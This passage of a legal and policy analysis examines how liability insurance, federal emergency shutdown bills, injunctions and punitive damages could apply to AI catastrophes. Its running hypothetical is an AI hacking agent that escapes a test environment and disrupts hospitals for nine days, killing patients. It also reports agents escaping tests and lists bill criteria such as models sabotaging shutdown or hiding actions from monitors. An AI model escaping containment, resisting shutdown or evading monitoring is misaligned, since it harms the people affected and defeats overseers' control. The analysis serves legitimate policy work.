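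Trout's argument that wealth already limits liability only partly answers the critics. It works for the $200 million start-up, but investors value the largest AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars. A ceiling of $16.3 billion would protect some of that wealth from victims' claims, though not all of it, since a developer's value might collapse after a disaster. The cap would have to be far higher for AI than for reactors, or rise with the size of the developer. Tran also questions whether governments should use public money to cover a private technology's risks when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or energy.

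Insurance for general-purpose agents is also hard to price, because they have no loss record like that of cars. Trout replies that nuclear insurers faced the same problem and relied on models of how an accident could happen. But engineers can trace how a pump failure leads to a meltdown. The Commission's draft report estimates a 5% chance of damage to a reactor core over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together, and nobody can yet produce a comparable figure for frontier agents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which also uses civilian nuclear power as its model for AI, concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear.

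The nuclear pool also depends on reactors failing one at a time, so that the owners of the 94 undamaged reactors can help pay for the damaged one. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, and a thousand of them could fail on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company, but not an AI developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to supply a $15 billion pool, each would owe $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor in the nuclear pool. Cloud companies and chipmakers could contribute, but they would object to paying for models they did not build.

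Finally, a reactor stays in one place, so the damage spreads from a known location and one court can take all the claims. An AI agent could disrupt hospitals in 40 countries, and their courts might disagree about whether this was one accident with a single liability cap or 40 accidents, each with its own cap. Tran argues that national liability laws are poorly suited to such harm, but doubts that rival governments will agree on a global scheme.

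### Rocket launches

American law on commercial space launches also combines insurance with government money. Before each launch, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss to the public that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The company must insure against that loss, up to $500 million. If Congress approves the money, the government may then pay claims above the insured amount, up to a limit that Congress set at $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, now well over $3 billion. The company is responsible for anything beyond that limit. The government is not known to have paid any claims under this law.

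This differs from the nuclear scheme in two useful ways. Companies do not pay for their rivals' accidents, so it could work in an industry with only a few firms. The amount of insurance also depends on the launch. A regulator could likewise require little insurance for testing an agent on isolated machines and much more for testing one that can reach the internet.

But someone would have to estimate the largest plausible loss. Engineers can calculate where a rocket's debris might fall and how many people live there, and large rockets normally carry a system that can end the flight within seconds. The hospital agent, by contrast, was loose for nine days and could have reached almost any computer connected to the internet.

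## When damages come too late: shutdown orders, injunctions and punitive damages

Even the best insurance scheme cannot bring the three patients back, and it may not have enough money after a large enough catastrophe. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover, according to the complaint that Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed that week.

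Three legal tools could be used before a large accident happens. The government could order a developer to stop using a model, a judge could forbid a dangerous practice, or a jury could punish a developer so heavily after a small accident that the whole industry works harder to prevent large ones.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require developers to report loss of control to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. The existing state laws require such a report only if there is a death or bodily injury. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify.

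The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, so an order could stop a laboratory test as well as a product on sale. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", so loss of control alone would not justify an order. The risk would have to be present or impending and meet the same thresholds as in the state laws (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage).

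This threshold applies to the risk, not to the number of people already hurt. In the hospital example, the Secretary could issue an order on the second day, before anyone had died, after finding that an agent able to disable hospitals might well kill more than 50 people. The order would still be valid if the agent later killed only three. Under the ARCH Act, by contrast, the families' rights would depend on how many people died.

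The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order by making a full written finding.
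4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. It might therefore lose the use of its best model for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. This gives one official a lot of power, but the developer can resume its work if the order was a mistake, and people could die if the Secretary wrongly refused to issue one.

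An order would also cover models derived from the suspended one, including fine-tuned versions and new models trained substantially on its outputs. Otherwise the developer could retrain the hacking agent slightly, rename it and restart the test the next day.

Anyone who disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. If the U.S. Attorney General asked a court to enforce the order, the judge would have to do so without requiring proof of "irreparable harm", which private claimants normally need, because the Secretary would already have found an imminent catastrophic risk.

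#### Effect on the families' claims

The bill would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier models, but it would preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence. The families could no longer cite a breach of California's reporting law, but they could cite a breach of the federal duties. A developer that had defied an emergency order would find it very hard to persuade a jury that it had been careful. However, nothing in the bill makes the lack of an order a defence.

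One provision of the bill would treat the 120 families worse than the three. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures. Nobody could sue that organisation for losses from a catastrophe, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. If it had carelessly approved the test environment, the 120 families could not sue it for negligence. The three families could try, because three deaths fall below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe.

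### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. A covered incident occurs when a model:

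- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and thereby causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

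In the hospital example, 120 deaths would meet the second test, but three would meet it only if the economic damage reached $100 million. Loss of control could cover both versions, because it requires no injury. The developer might argue that the agent was still pursuing the goal of the test, though by a terrible method. If somebody had instructed the agent to stay on the test machines, the government could answer that the definition expressly includes disobeying instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure".

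The developer would have a better argument under the bill's exclusion of incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill limits it to a "controlled environment", which the agent had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the developer could argue that its test was still running when the agent reached the hospital.

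The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. Lawmakers then cited that incident in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Read broadly, the exclusion would cover the incident they cited. Congress could fix this by stating that the exclusion ends once a model leaves its test environment.

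| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | Before any harm, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Only after a covered incident |
| Can loss of control alone justify an order? | No | Yes |
| Does it cover an escape from a test? | Yes | Unclear |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No fixed limit |
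| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

A company that received an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model had done. The families would later need those records to prove causation, and preserving the weights would make the shutdown reversible.

If another hospital used the same model to check drug doses, an abrupt shutdown might harm its patients. Under the bill, the department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. It must also consider requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

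Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber as of December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that left committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

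Even without either bill, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to temporarily block access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised orders, but officials who found the procedure too slow would have no alternative.

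### Copies that an order cannot reach

A shutdown order cannot recall weights that somebody has already copied. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them, but not a stranger running a stolen copy or the thousands of people who might have downloaded a published model. Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, also doubts that anyone could shut down a truly uncontrollable system after it escaped.

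How much an order can help depends on where the model is running. If an agent attacks a hospital from the developer's own computers, the developer can stop it by switching them off. But the agent in the hospital example was running on outside computers, so an order on the second day would have stopped the developer from launching more agents but might not have saved any of the three patients.

Orders are more useful against a second escape. According to the timeline in the LASST lawsuit, OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July, five days before the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had recognised a loss of control that day, a 72-hour deadline would have required it to report to the Commerce Department by 8 July, two days before the break-in. But the Secretary could have stopped the tests only by finding a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage,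 and a compromised software tool might not have been evidence of a risk that large. A power to pause testing for a week or two after any escape would fit that case better, and a short pause would cost the developer much less than a 45-day suspension.

### Irreparable harm

People can ask a judge for an injunction instead of waiting for the government to act. American courts traditionally prefer to award money, so a claimant usually has to show irreparable harm, which is harm that money could not adequately repair. Death is the clearest example. A cancelled operation that costs a hospital $20,000 is normally not irreparable, because a court can calculate the loss and order someone to pay it. Some courts make an exception if the defendant could never pay, and claimants might cite Anthropic's statement about insurance to argue that this would be so after a catastrophe.

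The claimant must also show that the harm is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that claimants seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial, must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. California's courts use a more flexible test, weighing the claimant's chance of winning at trial against the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime.

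Under these rules, an injunction would come too late for the hospital families. The patients did not know about the test beforehand, so they could not have asked a court to stop it. After the deaths, an injunction could protect other people but not the patients, and a federal court will not grant one on the basis of a past injury alone. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court refused him an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again, although he could still sue for damages.

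During the nine days, the hospital could easily have shown irreparable harm. But a judge could only have ordered the developer to do what was possible, and the developer did not yet know how to stop the agent.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, before any catastrophe had happened, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court for an injunction to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. They also allege a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or the public's use of property (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to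 Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers; and
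- deploying models that can get out of their developers' control.

The last two come closest to the hospital example, but in that example the developer had not deployed its agent. An order limited to deployed models might not cover laboratory tests.

The nonprofits say they had to divert staff and money from other work, so they face much the same standing argument as LASST does in its suit against OpenAI. If they overcome it, they will have to address the evidence about future harm.

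#### Whether catastrophe is likely enough

Much of that evidence consists of the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Defendants rarely describe the dangers of their own products in such terms.

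The companies can answer that these are opinions about a whole technology over many years. Amodei did not say that Anthropic's next model had a 25% chance of killing anyone. The claimants would need to connect the general risk to something these five companies are about to do.

The claimants have much better evidence about escapes and hacks. The complaint mentions several incidents, including an attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library, and it would not be hard to show that more are likely. But none of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and money could repair much of the damage. So the claimants can prove that some harms are likely and that others are irreparable, but they will find it hard to prove both about the same harm.

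Plaintiffs seeking a shutdown order might find some help in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the state's permission. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered it to close the site and remove the waste before the feared disaster happened, because serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that courts should require less certainty when the possible harm is more severe. A California court does not have to follow either opinion. But Ryan's approach suits AI better than a single standard of likelihood, because a 5% chance of a million deaths is far worse than a 90% chance of a hacked library catalogue.

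Ryan's approach still requires evidence. It could justify stopping almost anything if a claimant only had to allege a terrible enough outcome. The experts in *Wilsonville* could examine the soil, the waste and the ground sinking into the mine, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way.

#### How much a judge could stop

Another difficulty is that a judge would have to weigh the losses a freeze would cause to five of the world's leading AI companies and to everyone waiting for better products. The companies will probably also argue that a freeze would let Chinese developers take the lead, which is a more serious objection to a freeze than to liability.

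A narrower order would be easier to justify, such as one barring the five companies from testing hacking agents on any machine that can reach the internet. The claimants could cite actual escapes to support it, the companies could obey it without closing a laboratory, and it would have prevented the deaths in the hospital example. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the suit.

State governments are also asking for injunctions. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models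 share human values. The order Florida wants would be much easier to enforce, because a judge can check whether an outside overseer exists, while experts do not agree on how to prove that a model shares human values.

Governments can often get injunctions more easily than private claimants. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a breach of a local law that expressly allowed injunctions. California's Supreme Court held that if a government in that position will probably win at trial, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

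After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It could now argue that no harm is imminent. Florida could answer that OpenAI would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Courts are generally reluctant to rely on a voluntary pause that a defendant can end at any time.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of the most dangerous AI accidents, which would never lead to a successful claim because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would have stopped working. Developers would pay when they cause a smaller accident that a court can still deal with, so nobody would have to predict a catastrophe before the first accident. The smaller accident must be a near miss, meaning that it came from the same kind of failure that could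 have caused a catastrophe.

The size of the award follows from a simple formula:

**Punitive damages = expected uncollectable harm ÷ chance of an accident that a court can compensate**

Suppose a hacking test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 trillion ÷ 1,000,000, or $10 million. Suppose the test also has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a smaller accident, such as the deaths at the hospital. If the smaller accident happens, the jury should award $10 million ÷ 0.001, or $10 billion.

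The award is so large relative to three deaths because the developer has only a one-in-1,000 chance of having to pay it. Before the test, its expected cost to the developer is therefore $10 million, equal to the expected harm that the developer would otherwise impose on others without paying for it. A developer that could remove the catastrophic risk for $6 million would now have a reason to do so.

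The award does not depend on how many people the smaller accident killed, so 120 deaths would lead to the same $10 billion. Whether the developer regained control after nine minutes or nine days matters only as evidence of how close the accident came to being a catastrophe.

Punitive damages do not currently work this way. In California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and a careless developer has usually done none of these. Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness in such cases. California also bars punitive damages in most wrongful death claims. A dead patient's estate can seek them in its own claim, but must still prove more than carelessness.

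The formula also would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in unless Hugging Face had sued. A near miss that injures nobody may be just as strong a warning, but no one would have an injury claim that a court could add punitive damages to.

### The Supreme Court's limits

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages, and Weil's formula would often produce awards above that limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal crash, which exposed him to a judgment larger than his policy covered. The Utah courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award. It wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is substantial,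 a punitive award equal to it may be the most the Constitution allows.

This table applies that guidance to the $10 billion award, with each death worth $5 million.

| | Three deaths | 120 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $15 million | $600 million |
| Award under Weil's formula | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Ratio to compensation | 667 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Largest award at 9 to 1 | $135 million | $5.4 billion |
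| Largest award at 1 to 1 | $15 million | $600 million |

The limit restricts awards most after the smallest accidents, even though a near miss is most useful as a warning when it has killed few people. Under a nine-to-one ratio, a jury could impose about half of the intended award after 120 deaths but little more than 1% after three.

The Court did leave room for higher ratios when especially outrageous conduct has caused only a small economic loss. That exception would rarely help here, since the developer may have run its test in good faith and $15 million is not a small loss. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Almost all of the $10 trillion of harm in Weil's calculation would fall on such people, and none of it has happened.

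The limit on the ratio of punitive damages to actual injury applies whatever a jury's reason for awarding them. Weil's supporters could say that the ratio is irrelevant because the award is a price for taking a risk and not a punishment, which makes sense as economics but does not remove the limit. A legislature might do better to create a separate civil penalty for near misses, paid to the state. Courts judge such penalties under other constitutional rules, which also forbid grossly excessive amounts but do not normally use a single-digit ratio. Paying the state would also avoid giving three families more than $3 billion each for a catastrophe that did not occur.

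### Estimating the chances

The formula also requires two probabilities that nobody knows. This table shows how the award changes when experts' estimates of them vary by a factor of ten in either direction, with the cost of the catastrophe held at $10 trillion.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Smaller accident: 1 in 100 | Smaller accident: 1 in 1,000 | Smaller accident: 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
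| 1 in 10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

The largest award is 10,000 times the smallest. A jury would have to choose between them after hearing from experts on each side. Knowing that an accident had happened might lead the jury to overestimate the danger. Juries already estimate uncertain things, such as how much a dead child would have earned, but they have wage statistics for that.

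The formula can also produce results that jurors would find strange. If a developer made small accidents ten times rarer without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, the award for each accident would be ten times larger, because courts would have to collect the same expected cost from a tenth as many accidents. This is logical, but the developer's lawyers would tell the jury that their client was paying more because it had become safer.

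Deterrence also depends on whether the developer can pay. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion award has an expected cost of $10 million, but only about $200,000 for a start-up worth $200 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Insurance could cover the shortfall for ordinary damages, but California does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

A rough estimate might still improve the developer's incentives if it was not far too high, so these problems do not justify an award of zero, which is what current law would usually produce after a careless but honest test. There would also be less guesswork if developers paid before the test instead of after an accident. In the first illustration, the government could charge a $10 million fee for running the test. The fee would not depend on the chance of a smaller accident, would avoid the limits on punitive damages,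 and would work even if no accident ever led to a lawsuit. Officials would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they could revise the estimate for later tests as evidence came in, while a jury decides only once.
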